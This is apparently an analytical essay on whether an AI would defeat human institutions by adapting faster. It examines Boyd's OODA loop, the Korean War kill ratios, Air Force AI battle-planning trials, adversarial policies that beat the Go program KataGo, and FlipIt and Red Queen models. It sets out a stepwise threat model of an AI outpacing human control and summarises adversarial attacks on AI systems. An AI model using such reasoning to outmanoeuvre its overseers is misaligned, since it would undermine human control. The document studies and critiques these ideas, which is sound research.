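# Speed of adaptation in open-ended conflict between AI and human institutions

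## The claim that the side that adapts faster wins

Adaptation, in a conflict, means changing one's strategy in response to what the opponent does. Many people believe that the side that adapts faster will win. In the American military, this view is associated with John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The loop has shaped thinking about decision advantage for two generations, according to War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College. Criminologists have made a similar argument about thieves and locks. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) apply the view to conflict between AI and human institutions, meaning the armies, agencies, companies, courts and legislatures through which people act together. They argue that an advanced AI would work at machine speed, a pace set by computation, without waiting for a human decision, and that human institutions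 would lose because they could not keep up.

### Strategy cycles

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest contest in which a player benefits from adapting. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. A loop like this is called a strategy cycle. No strategy in the cycle remains the best, because each one has a counter-strategy, a way of acting that beats what the opponent is doing now.

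A player who never changes is easy to beat. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of an opponent who, over 100 rounds, plays rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times. If a win scores one point and a loss minus one, scissors gains an average of 0.35 points a round against this opponent, because it wins 60% of the time and loses 25%. Paper would gain 0.10 and rock would lose 0.45. Anyone who has kept a tally therefore plays scissors. But this assumes that the opponent won't change, and if he switches to rock, the tally-keeper loses every round until the tally favors a different move. A tally can also miss a pattern. An opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation plays each a third of the time, as a random player would, but anybody who spots the order can win every round.

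The safe way to play rock-paper-scissors is to choose among the three options at random, with equal probability. Every reply to that strategy breaks even on average, so an opponent gains nothing by studying it. Real players tend not to manage this. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) found in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* that people in the laboratory drift round the cycle instead.

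Cycles also make it possible to keep winning without getting better. Many game-playing programs train by self-play, in which each new version learns to beat the one before. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that this works only if beating the latest version means beating the earlier ones too. In a cycle, a new version can beat the latest one but lose to an earlier one, so a long run of local improvements can produce no overall improvement.

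Much richer games than rock-paper-scissors contain cycles. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to outplay any human. Yet amateurs beat the new program, which beats KataGo, which beats professionals. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) had argued that cycles in games like Go become rarer near the highest skill levels, but this one includes a player well above human level. KataGo's network stayed fixed throughout, while its opponent learned to beat it.

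### What makes a conflict open-ended

Computers can find safe strategies even for some enormous games. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) presents a very close approximation of such a strategy for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 319 trillion decision points. The researchers measured the strategy's exploitability, which is how much it gives away on average to the opponent best able to exploit it. Their standard for "essentially solved" was that a perfect opponent, playing 200 hands an hour for twelve hours a day over seventy years, could not reliably tell the strategy from an exact solution. An opponent gains almost nothing by adapting quickly to such a strategy, because it has almost no weakness to exploit.

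The guarantee holds for two players whose gains and losses cancel out. It fails with more players, or when gains and losses do not cancel. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Equal Share*, show this with a vote among three people, each of whom picks 0 or 1. If all agree, nobody gains. Otherwise, each member of the majority gains half a point and the third player loses one point. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by switching alone, and so is everyone choosing 1. But a player who follows the first equilibrium while the other two follow the second loses every round. Ge and colleagues also prove that in some games no strategy secures an equal share against opponents who are free to adapt. The guarantee therefore does not cover wars and political struggles, which have allies, bystanders and outcomes that ruin everybody.

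Open-ended conflicts also lack a fixed list of moves. The economist G. L. S. Shackle complained in 1972 that game theory assumes players know all the possibilities and so rules out surprise, "the most powerful and incise element in the whole art of war". Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, quotes this complaint and tries to answer it by distinguishing learning, in which a player rules out possibilities, from discovery, in which she adds ones she had not conceived of. In his opening example, a manager delegates a job to an agent, believing he has only two options. He takes a third, which pays him well and leaves her with nothing. The next time they meet, they are playing a different game, and she does the work herself. Schipper shows that in a finite game such discoveries can come to an end, leaving the players with a stable understanding of the game.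 Outside such games, new technology keeps creating moves to discover.

Crime provides everyday examples. *Future Imperfect*, which Ekblom wrote as a British Home Office researcher in 2001/02, describes public buildings that protected their fittings with oddly shaped bolts, until mail-order catalogues began to sell a spanner that could grip any shape. Thieves also learned to silence a common car alarm with quick-setting foam. In a later essay, *Terrorism* (2015), Ekblom traced the long contest between safe-breakers, who used thermic lances and diamond-tipped drills, and safe-makers, who used manganese steel and heat-conducting copper. In his account, an apparent balance in such a contest is a stand-off that lasts until somebody invents something.

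An open-ended conflict is a contest in which no known strategy is safe against every reply and nobody can list all the possible moves in advance. When both sides keep adapting to each other, the process is called co-adaptation, and it can be slow. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing distinguishes two ways that offenders adapt. Offenders may change their behaviour to get round a preventive measure, though this seldom cancels the measure's whole benefit. Over a longer period, offenders as a population discover new opportunities. A measure can therefore prevent a good deal of crime before it stops working.

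### The claim in steps

The argument from speed turns on how long that takes.

1. In an open-ended conflict, a side stays ahead only by finding counter-strategies to what its opponent is doing now.
2. A counter-strategy takes time to find, and then more time to spread from the people who found it to the rest of their side.
3. The faster side answers each new counter-strategy while it is still spreading.
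4. The slower side's counter-strategies therefore expire before they matter, while those of the faster side last long enough to do damage.
5. In a conflict with human institutions, an AI would be the faster side.
6. So the AI would win.

Suppose a police force needs 90 days to spread a new anti-fraud method to all its stations at an even rate. If fraudsters need 180 days to get around the method, the whole force can use it for 90 days. If they need 30, only a third of the stations have it when it stops working, and the others gain nothing by adopting it. The comparison in steps 3 and 4 is therefore between the time one side needs to spread a method and the time the other needs to counter it. The time the police spend finding a method determines how often they can introduce a new one, but not how long each one works, provided the fraudsters do not see it before its first use.

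A side can respond to an opponent's adaptation in more than one way. *Synthetic Counteradaptation* (2026) distinguishes cancelling the advantage the opponent gained from preventing the opponent from making sophisticated adaptations at all. The argument can hold even if the slower side keeps improving, since *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that institutions may improve and still fall behind changing demands.

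The claim is old and takes several forms. Ekblom wrote in *Future Imperfect* that "if we don't innovate faster than criminals, crime will surely increase", and that knowledge of what works loses value over time. In 2025, RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, predicted that uncrewed aircraft would manoeuvre faster than adversaries could detect them, orient themselves or counter them.

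### The parts of the response lag

Response lag is the time between an opponent's change and one's own working response. It includes noticing the change, devising a response, and putting it into use. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares the problem to stopping a car, where perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to react.

The attempts to repair the Go program KataGo show that a remedy can be quick to devise but slow to put into use. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that from December 2022 the program started a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from hand-written positions of the kind that had defeated it. Two months into the retraining, KataGo's creator David Wu wrote in the online discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that the network's judgement was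 still improving and showed no sign of settling. KataGo did learn to defend well against the original attack, but Tseng and colleagues then trained a variant of the attack that won 65% of its games against the network of December 2023. In February 2024 the developer added positions from that variant to the training. Another variant still won 56% of its games against the network of May 2024, even with KataGo searching far more deeply. These repairs were slow because of the training itself, since no committee or procurement office delayed them.

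Faster computation most directly shortens the time a side needs to devise a response, as long as it can calculate the response or test it in simulation. It also shortens the time needed to notice a change, to the extent that noticing means searching records, but it cannot make the opponent reveal a new tactic sooner. A side can put a response into use quickly when the response is new software for machines it already controls. Computation helps only a little when the response requires factories, trained people or a vote in parliament. Some of that slowness has a purpose, since Ekblom notes that hurried laws against particular crimes tend to go wrong and have unforeseen side effects.

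All three parts include a feedback delay, the time a side spends waiting to see whether something worked. A faster computer does not make a bridge fail sooner or a patient recover earlier. A simulation shortens the delay only if it is accurate enough to replace the real trial.

An answer that works in one place must still spread to everyone else who needs it, which takes time beyond the response lag. Computation and networks shorten that time when the answer is information. In one case in *Future Imperfect*, a mathematics student cracked a satellite broadcaster's security code and put the procedure on the Internet, and the company's revenue began to fall drastically. Methods that require practice or equipment spread more slowly.

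### Four things that people call speed

Reacting quickly means carrying out a response that somebody has already chosen. The RSIS article gives the example of AI that intercepts hypersonic missiles under pre-set protocols. Such a system may act sooner than any human crew could, but it follows the same plan until somebody changes it.

A side that thinks faster can do more reasoning before each move, but more reasoning doesn't always correct a mistaken judgment. When Wang and colleagues let the Go program KataGo examine ten million positions per move, their own program still won 72% of the games because KataGo kept misjudging one kind of encircling group of stones. Faster reasoning also isn't necessarily better reasoning. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) describes AI that matches human security experts at up to 3,600 times their speed, but argues that it still reasons at the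 human level.

Quick learning means changing the strategy itself after little time or little experience. An animal that learns within its lifetime does this more quickly than a species that changes only through its genes. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) puts learning at milliseconds for AI systems and days or weeks for people, and changes in institutional rules at months or years. But the milliseconds refer to single small adjustments, and a useful change of strategy may take a great many of them. In a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), roughly fifty AI generations pass within each human generation, yet the AI population typically needs 600 to 2,200 of its own generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, to come close to its best-adapted type.

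A side's speed of adaptation also depends on how quickly it can update all its members. One battalion may solve a problem while the next has not heard of the solution. Copies of a single AI model could in principle all be updated at once, so a solution would spread almost instantly, but they would also share any weakness in the new version. Even Go programs built separately from KataGo shared one of its weaknesses, and a human expert used it to beat one of them, Leela Zero, without computer help.

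Step 5 needs quick learning and quick updating. Much of the evidence that people offer for it concerns reaction or thinking.

### Testing the claim

Evidence on the claim comes from military theory, mathematical models of a fast player against a slow one, and experiments in which two sides adapt to each other. It also comes from records of move and counter-move in the wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and Ukraine and in the contest over software flaws. Medicine, drug law and stock markets offer cases of slow institutions facing faster opponents, and newer work addresses AI directly, through argument or simulation. In each case, the questions are which side was faster, whether it won, and whether speed was the reason. The last is the hardest to answer from records of real conflicts, because the faster side may also have had more money, more people or better information.

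## Military theory: Boyd's decision cycle and its critics

John Boyd (1927–1997) was a fighter pilot and colonel in the US Air Force who spent much of his later life on a general theory of conflict. He never formally published it. Apart from one short essay, he presented his ideas with slides in more than 1,500 briefings, revising them as he went. Most people have therefore learned the theory from somebody else's summary. *Coming Full Circle with Boyd's OODA Loop Ideas* (Angerman, 2004) surveyed writing on the subject from 1976 to 2003 and found a wide variety of interpretations. Some writers treated the loop as a theory of competition, others as a model of information processing. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) made Boyd's own words easier to check by printing transcripts of his lectures. Its long introduction, by Osinga, a retired Dutch air force officer, defends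 Boyd against his critics.

### Where the theory came from

In the mid-1970s the Air Force compared two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and the YF-17. Boyd made everyone who had a computer simulation name the better aircraft before seeing the flight data, and some of them got it wrong. Calculations based on energy (an aircraft's height and speed) had predicted a close contest, but the YF-16 won easily because it could switch between manoeuvres more quickly. The test pilots also sometimes gave up energy on purpose, against the accepted advice to conserve it. By slowing and turning hard, a pilot could make an attacker overshoot and then get behind him. In his briefing "A New Conception for Air to Air Combat", Boyd concluded that a pilot should work at a faster tempo than his opponent, so as to seem unpredictable and confuse him, and he proposed the same rule for war in general.

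Boyd's essay "Destruction and Creation" (1976) describes how people keep their ideas in line with a changing world. People build concepts from what they observe, then use those concepts to decide what to observe next. According to Boyd, someone who keeps refining a single concept will run into more and more observations that do not fit it. To recover, they must break several old concepts into parts, which Boyd called "destructive deduction", and combine some of the parts into a new concept, which he called "creative induction". One of Boyd's favourite examples was the snowmobile, whose inventor combined parts of earlier machines.

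Boyd supported this argument with three results from mathematics and physics. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of logic that includes whole-number arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and that nobody can prove the system's consistency from within it. Werner Heisenberg showed that nobody can determine both the position and the velocity of a particle exactly. The second law of thermodynamics states that disorder increases in a closed system. Boyd inferred from these results that people who look only at their own concept will grow more confused.

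None of the three results is about people or organisations. Boyd writes Heisenberg's principle as ΔV × ΔQ > h/m, where ΔV is the uncertainty in velocity, ΔQ the uncertainty in position, h Planck's constant (a very small number) and m the mass of the object. For anything as heavy as a tank, the right-hand side is practically zero. The critic James Hasik dismissed this way of reasoning as argument by analogy. Osinga replies that eminent scientists such as Ilya Prigogine and Murray Gell-Mann also carried ideas from physics into the study of society. Their example doesn't make Boyd's inference valid, because physics can't settle whether people get caught out by refining an old idea.

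### Observe, orient, decide, act

Boyd described his decision cycle to a class of Marine Corps officers in 1989. A person observes what is going on and uses this to form images and impressions of the situation, which Boyd called orientation. He then decides what to do and acts. He observes the consequences, along with whatever else has changed, and repeats the cycle. It is usually called the OODA loop, after the initials of observe, orient, decide and act.

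*Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* notes that in 1989 Boyd was still describing one step after another, and that he needed a diagram only when he prepared his last briefing, "The Essence of Winning and Losing". In the finished diagram, which Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* reproduces, a decision is a hypothesis and an action is a test of it. Feedback runs from both to observation. Two more arrows, labelled "implicit guidance and control", run from orientation straight to observation and to action. In this model, a trained pilot who recognises a situation can act without stopping to decide.

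Orientation takes up the largest part of Boyd's diagram because it affects every other step. It combines a person's genetic heritage, cultural traditions and previous experience with new information and the ability to take ideas apart and put them together. A commander with a mistaken picture of the enemy looks in the wrong places and considers the wrong options, however quickly he decides. Osinga points out that someone can react very fast and still be constantly surprised, which means he has not learned anything. Repeating the loop quickly counts as adaptation only if the picture itself changes.

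### Getting inside the opponent's cycle

Boyd advised combatants to "get inside" the opponent's loop. One side acts, and while the other is still observing and working out a reply, the first side acts again. The reply then suits a situation that no longer exists. Boyd called this a mismatch between what the opponent perceives and what he has to react to. The military historian Martin van Creveld compared the slower side to a chess player who is allowed only one move for every two his opponent makes.

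In the popular account, the errors also compound. *A Critique of The Boyd Theory* (Polk, 1999) quotes a summary in which each action by the slower side misses by more than the last, until that side ceases to function. Delay alone does not make errors compound. Suppose one side changes the situation every four minutes and the other needs ten minutes to respond. If the slower side takes a fresh look before each decision, its information is always ten minutes old when it acts. That may be enough to lose, but the margin of error stays the same. If the slower side instead tries to answer every change in turn, after an hour it will have faced fifteen changes and answered six, and each answer will lag further behind the change that prompted it.

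The margin can also grow because pressure makes people slower. Boyd relied on both effects. He asked his class to imagine an officer already working at 80% of his capacity whose boss gives him a second task, then a third, and insists on all of them. When a man's life is at stake, Boyd said, he starts "coming unglued". Osinga stresses that in Boyd's theory confusion must be combined with physical danger. A side that only decides faster, without threatening anyone, should not expect its opponent to collapse.

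Boyd also did not think that a side had to be fast. "I can be slow as long as I slow his down even more", he told the class. His example was the guerrillas in Vietnam, who moved slowly but set the pace because the American forces were so disoriented. A side can slow its opponent's responses with deception, ambiguity and attacks on communications. It should also vary its own rhythm, since the opponent can learn a steady one.

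For Boyd, speed matters most in tactics. Strategic adaptation takes longer and involves doctrine, alliances and the will to fight. Napoleon's career, as Boyd told it, is an example. In his early campaigns, Napoleon moved quickly and unpredictably and beat larger armies piece by piece. Later he relied on massed artillery and dense columns of infantry, at a growing cost in lives. In Spain, Wellington worked out how to beat these methods, and he beat them the same way at Waterloo. He could take years to develop his answer because Napoleon kept using the same methods.

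In the popular version of Boyd's theory, the side that observes, orients, decides and acts faster wins. Osinga cites a 1996 planning document in which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff promised that American forces would complete these four steps much more quickly than their opponents. Boyd never drew the simple diagram of four boxes in a circle that most people take for the theory. But the popular version has some basis in his work. Osinga concedes that Boyd often recommended speed, and Boyd ended his briefing on air combat with the line "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives".

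*Speed versus Quickness* describes a case in which the popular version of Boyd's loop and his own version lead to different conclusions. Side B goes through its loops faster, but side A has arranged events so that B hurries in the wrong direction and meets a threat it did not foresee. Under the popular version, B should win. According to the article, Boyd would have said that A had the quicker loop, because A controlled the pace and shape of the action.

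### The kill ratio over Korea

Advocates of the theory have most often supported it with the air war over Korea (1950–53), in which American F-86 Sabres fought Soviet-built MiG-15s. The US Air Force reported that its pilots shot down ten MiGs for every Sabre they lost. The figure was puzzling because the MiG climbed and accelerated better and could fly higher. Boyd used the loop to explain it. The Sabre's bubble canopy gave its pilot a better view, so he could observe and orient himself sooner. Its hydraulic controls, which Boyd compared to power steering, let him reverse a turn faster than the MiG could follow. After a few reversals, the MiG would end up in front of the Sabre's guns.

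Stephen Robinson, an Australian army historian, repeated the ten-to-one kill ratio in a book before another historian corrected him. His later paper, *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, traces how the ratio has been questioned. As early as 1985, the American officer Walter Kross pointed out that the average hid a rise from 4.9 to 1 before 1953 to 20 to 1 in the last six months of the war. Later historians lowered the average. Kenneth Werrell put it at 8.2 to 1, and Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson at about 5.8 to 1. Thomas McKelvey Cleaver's estimates range from 1.1 to 1 up to 1.5 to 1.

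The original number was too high partly because of how the Air Force counted. According to Cleaver, it did not record a Sabre as a combat loss if it got back to base, even if it never flew again. By 1952 the Air Force credited pilots with kills based on gun-camera film in which the MiG neither exploded nor went down. It attributed 110 of its 224 lost Sabres to enemy action, a share that the Russian historian Igor Seidov finds suspiciously low.

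The ratio also depended on who was flying the MiGs. Dildy and Thompson estimate that the Sabres achieved only 1.4 to 1 against two elite Soviet divisions, the 303rd and the 324th, and about 9 to 1 against all other Soviet, Chinese and North Korean units. Both groups flew MiG-15s with the same canopy and controls, so the aircraft cannot account for a difference of that size. Experience and training are the obvious explanation. But the comparison is imperfect, because the elite divisions went home in early 1952 and other things changed afterwards. American pilots began to lie in wait over Chinese airfields, and by early 1953 there were many more Sabres. Later Sabres also had more responsive controls than the first model, so some of the improvement may be due to the advantage that Boyd described.

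Several of the other causes have little to do with decision cycles. At very high speeds the MiG-15 could flip over and go into a spin, which probably explains many of the kills credited to Sabre pilots who had not fired a shot. Seidov reports that between January and August 1952, two of the replacement Soviet divisions suffered almost half their losses during take-off or landing. Soviet pilots also had orders not to cross the coast, because their capture could expose the Soviet role in the war. A damaged Sabre could therefore escape by flying out to sea, which made the American record look better.

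Boyd's mechanism may still have given the Sabre some advantage, but a decisive one should have shown against the best Soviet pilots, and the Sabres came out only slightly ahead of them. Robinson also notes that Boyd denied basing the loop on Korea and said it came from the YF-16 and YF-17 tests. Discrediting the ten-to-one figure therefore removes the example that persuaded many readers, but it does not refute the theory. Those readers included the strategist Colin Gray, who cited the ratio when he praised the loop as a grand theory.

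Slower adaptation was also under way. The Soviet air force replaced whole divisions instead of individual pilots, so new arrivals had no veterans to learn from and had to learn everything from scratch. China rotated its MiG units through the war to give as many pilots as possible some combat experience. Its air force grew from a small body of trainees in 1949 to a large jet force within four years. A kill ratio includes the Chinese losses but not what the survivors learned. It also doesn't measure how well the MiG pilots did their main task, stopping bombers. By Cleaver's account, they kept the Americans from bombing North Korea at will.

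### Critics and defenders

A fighter pilot sees his opponent and moves his own aircraft, but a general depends on other people for both. Robert Bateman, a US Army captain whose criticism Polk summarises, argued that an army assembles its picture of the enemy from many imperfect reports, and that a senior commander can act only by giving orders, each of which starts further decision loops lower down. The British officer J. P. Storr also thought it unsafe to draw conclusions about commanding large formations from the design of aircraft. Polk, an Army major, replied that the confusion of ground combat makes it harder to outpace an opponent but creates more openings for anyone who can. However, confusion affects both sides. To use an opening, a commander must hear of it and get his troops there before it closes, and Bateman expected both steps to be slow.

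Storr went further and denied that OODA loops exist, arguing that many decisions are in progress at once at every level of a real headquarters. Boyd had already taught that each level has its own cycle, which is longer at higher levels, and that the quick rhythm of small units should fit inside the slower rhythm of large ones. He wanted senior commanders to set the aim, leave their subordinates free to act, and rely on trust and common training instead of detailed orders. This answers Storr, but it makes the claim about speed less definite, because an army with quick companies and a slow headquarters has no single speed to compare with its opponent's. Letting companies act on their own shortens each company's response, but it does not pass on what one company learns to the others.

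Other critics object that valuing speed too highly leads to haste, as Thomas Hughes argued in his 2001 article "The Cult of the Quick". Another common complaint, which Osinga records, is that speed matters little in strategy or in a long insurgency. Osinga replies that Boyd thought so too, and that the critics have attacked the popular version of Boyd's theory.

Robinson compares Boyd's loop with the method of Erich Hartmann, the German pilot who shot down more aircraft than any other pilot, with 352 official kills. Hartmann also used a four-step cycle: see, decide, attack, break. If he could surprise an enemy, he made one pass at close range and left. If the enemy had seen him, he took what he called a coffee break and waited for a better chance. He thought dogfights were a waste of time and therefore dangerous. Robinson concludes that Boyd's loop is about winning dogfights and Hartmann's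 is about avoiding them. This overstates the difference, since Boyd told his 1989 class that in a battle among many aircraft a pilot should get in, shoot and get out before somebody attacks him from behind. But Hartmann's record suggests that choosing which fights to enter can matter more than being quick once in them.

The most damaging criticism concerns Boyd's method. Osinga, though sympathetic, acknowledges that Boyd tested no hypotheses, worked from secondary sources and was somewhat selective in his history. Boyd told his class that he could not study all of military history and had taken "snapshots" of the key parts. These include the German invasion of France in 1940 and the Israeli rescue of hostages at Entebbe in 1976, both won by fast attackers. Such cases show that a fast side can win in the way Boyd described, and they suggest what later researchers should look for. They cannot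 show how often the faster side wins, because Boyd did not also collect cases in which fast attackers failed or slow defenders held out. They also cannot separate the effect of speed from the effects of surprise, training or numbers, which often accompany it.

The definition of speed is another problem. Boyd credited the Vietnamese guerrillas with the faster tempo although they moved slowly, and *Speed versus Quickness* attributes the quicker loop to the side whose loops were slower. If analysts decide who was quicker after they know who won, no battle can count against the theory. In a fair test, analysts would measure how long each side took to respond before checking who won.

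Some defenders answer that Boyd was not trying to make predictions. Polk compares him to Clausewitz, who wanted theory to educate a commander's mind, not to accompany him to the battlefield. Osinga, borrowing a phrase from Gray, calls the work a "partial theory". This reasonably defends the loop as a way of teaching officers to think, and Robinson too considers it useful despite its flaws. But people who use the loop to forecast that a faster AI would defeat human institutions are treating it as a predictive theory, and Boyd did not supply the evidence that this use requires.

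### AI in the planning cycle

The popular version of the loop is easy to apply to AI, as in the RSIS prediction about uncrewed aircraft. The US Air Force has measured a narrower effect, the time software saves in drawing up plans. In 2025 it ran a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

In the second experiment, DASH-2, planners received a list of targets and a fixed supply of aircraft and weapons, and had to plan an attack in detail. Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reported that machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. A general told Breaking Defense (2025), a news outlet, that the software planned about 400 times faster than human staff, but not all its plans would have worked. In one case,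 according to the U.S. Air Force, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

The third experiment, DASH-3, involved broader problems, such as moving aircraft whose home base was damaged or protecting a warship adrift. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied the software, and military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The software was up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. A 90% saving would cut 19 minutes to about two, although Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, also spoke of plans in under one minute.

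There is little doubt that the software is fast, but the comparison of quality is biased towards the machines because it sets the best of several tools against typical human participants. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) explains that the organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people often forgot or misremembered parts of it. They would probably have done better in a familiar job, with data they knew. But war also brings unfamiliar problems and tired, junior staff, so the conditions were not unrealistic.

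Generating candidate plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a workable plan. If all 13 took equally long, shortening one by 90% would cut the total time by about 7%. Developers could write software for the other 12, as Breaking Defense notes. However, none of the tools in the experiment was ready for operational use, and the Air Force wants people to make the final decision. A commander who receives 30 times as many options may need longer to choose among them, unless software also does most of the choosing.

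The experiment provides less evidence about orientation, the part of the loop that Boyd thought most important. The company behind the best tool had adjusted every spreadsheet in the briefing beforehand and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use, so people had already done some of the orienting. Data on an enemy's new tactic would not arrive in that form. The organisers also judged whether the plans were viable and valid, not whether they would beat an opponent who was changing his own plans in reply.

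Boyd expected the slower side to break down from fear and overload, but an opponent could not slow an AI planner by frightening or stressing it. Deception can still work against AI, as the repeated defeats of the Go program KataGo showed.

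## Mathematical models of a fast player against a slow one

A mathematical model can isolate the effect of speed, which the air war over Korea could not. The modeller makes one player faster, keeps everything else the same and works out who gains. The result holds only under the rules the modeller chose, and small changes to those rules can reverse it.

### Rock-paper-scissors with a delay

A made-up example shows how a response lag leads to wins and losses. Two people play many rounds of rock-paper-scissors, scoring one point for a win and minus one for a loss. The slow player can change his move only once every T rounds, and each time he switches to whatever beats the fast player's current move. The fast player takes d rounds to notice, work out an answer and switch to it, where d is less than T.

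Suppose she is playing rock when he switches to paper. She loses for d rounds, changes to scissors, and wins the remaining T − d rounds until he switches again. Her average score per round is therefore

((T − d) − d) / T = 1 − 2d/T.

If he switches every ten rounds and she answers after one, she averages 0.8. If she needs five rounds, she averages zero. If she needs nine, she averages −0.8, even though she still answers before he switches again. To come out ahead, she has to answer in less than half the time he keeps each move.

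Suppose her nine-round lag consists of four rounds watching until she is sure of his new move, four thinking and one acting. If a computer did her thinking instantly, her lag would fall to five rounds and her average would rise from −0.8 to 0. To raise it further, she would have to shorten the watching or the acting, because she would have no thinking time left to save. Each round cut from any part of the lag adds 2/T to her average, which is 0.2 here. If the slow player disguises his moves so that she must watch for two extra rounds, her average falls by 0.4.

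He can also cancel the advantage of her speed with the safe strategy of random, equally likely moves, but only if he draws a new move every round. If he keeps each random move for ten rounds, she breaks even on average until her answer is ready, then wins every round until he draws again. Her average is 1 − d/T, where d is her lag and T is the number of rounds he keeps each move, so a lag of one round gives her 0.9. Randomising therefore protects a player who is slow to learn, but not one who is slow to act. It is also impossible to randomise this way in an open-ended conflict, because nobody has a full list of moves to draw from.

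### FlipIt, a game of secret takeovers

The fast player in that example can watch her opponent, but someone defending a computer network often cannot, because intruders hide. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models such intrusions as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for a single resource, such as a password or a server. Each player has a button. Pressing it gives the player control, but the press is wasted if the player already had control. Neither player sees the other's presses, so pressing is also the only way to find out who was in control. A player's score is the share of time in control minus a penalty for pressing.

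In the simplest version, both players press at regular intervals, each starting at a random moment. The slower player then has control for a share of the time equal to

slower rate / (2 × faster rate).

If the faster player presses ten times as often, the slower player presses in only one of every ten intervals between the faster player's presses. That press falls at a random point in the interval, so the slower player holds control for half of that interval on average, which is 5% of the total time.

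| Presses by the faster player for each press by the slower one | Slower player's share of control |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.5% |

Going from equal speed to double speed gains a player 25 percentage points of control, while raising a tenfold lead to a hundredfold lead gains 4.5. Whether those last few points matter depends on what the slower player wants. An attacker who needs only a minute to copy a secret file may succeed with control for 0.5% of the time. The game suits contests for lasting control, and van Dijk and colleagues exclude one-off missions.

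The cost of pressing can drive the slower player out. Suppose each press costs the slower player as much as one day of control is worth. If the faster player presses every ten days, each of the slower player's presses brings five days of control on average, well above its cost. If the faster player presses every day, each brings only half a day on average, so the slower player does best to stop. In general, the slower player should give up once the faster player's rate exceeds 1/(2k) presses per day, where k is the cost of the slower player's press in days of control.

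Each press also takes points from the player who makes it. Van Dijk and colleagues calculated the rates at which neither player could gain by changing only its own speed. At this equilibrium, a player who loses a tenth as many points per press presses ten times as often. That player has control 95% of the time and a net score of 90% after subtracting the points lost to pressing, while the other player only breaks even. The faster player moves more often because each move takes less from its score, so an institution facing an AI could gain by making its own moves take fewer resources. Van Dijk and colleagues give defenders the same advice and recommend virtual machines, which are simulated computers that an owner can easily rebuild from a clean copy.

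Speed counts for much less when one player can predict the other. Suppose the attacker learns, each time he presses, when the defender last pressed. If she presses at regular intervals, he can press right after her every time and keep control almost permanently without pressing more often than she does. To make him give up, she would have to press at a rate above 1/k, twice the rate that discourages an attacker who knows nothing about her timing. She can instead draw her intervals from an exponential distribution, so that knowing when she last pressed doesn't help him predict her next press. If both then press equally often, she keeps control about 37% of the time.

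An attacker can discover a regular schedule without advance knowledge. Oakley and Oprea (2019), in *QFlip*, built a program that learned the game by trial and error. Against an opponent who pressed at regular intervals, it learned to press right after each press.

FlipIt models how often a player acts, not how quickly a player learns. Every move succeeds, and neither player has to invent anything. Van Dijk and colleagues sketch a variant closer to adaptation, in which the attacker can use either a published method of intrusion or a zero-day, which exploits a flaw the defender does not know about. The defender can either patch the machine, which takes less effort, or reinstall its software. Patching does not remove an attacker who used a zero-day, so against that attacker, patching every hour is no better than patching every month. A fast defender can also lose value to an insider. *BG-FlipIn*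 (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds one who steals or leaks part of what the defender holds. If the insider leaks half, a defender who has control 95% of the time gets only the value of having it 47.5% of the time.

### The Red Queen: when faster evolution pays

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen tells Alice that it takes all the running you can do to keep in the same place. Biologists use her name for the hypothesis that species must keep evolving to survive because their enemies do too. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) explains that species become no fitter on average.

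Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, worked out whether the faster species does better in such a conflict. In their model, two populations, say hosts and parasites, each have two strategies. The hosts win when the strategies match, and the parasites win when they differ. While the hosts are winning, a mutant parasite with the other strategy does better than other parasites, and its descendants take over. Then a mutant host does the same, and so on through a four-step strategy cycle.

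A population can evolve faster because it has shorter generations, more frequent mutations, more members or stronger selection, which means that payoffs have a larger effect on who reproduces. All four helped in the long run. For very rare mutations, and populations that are equal in size and strength of selection, Veller and colleagues derived a formula. It implies that the time the hosts spend winning, divided by the time they spend losing, is

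(1 + φr) / (r + φ), where φ = (1 + w)^(N − 1).

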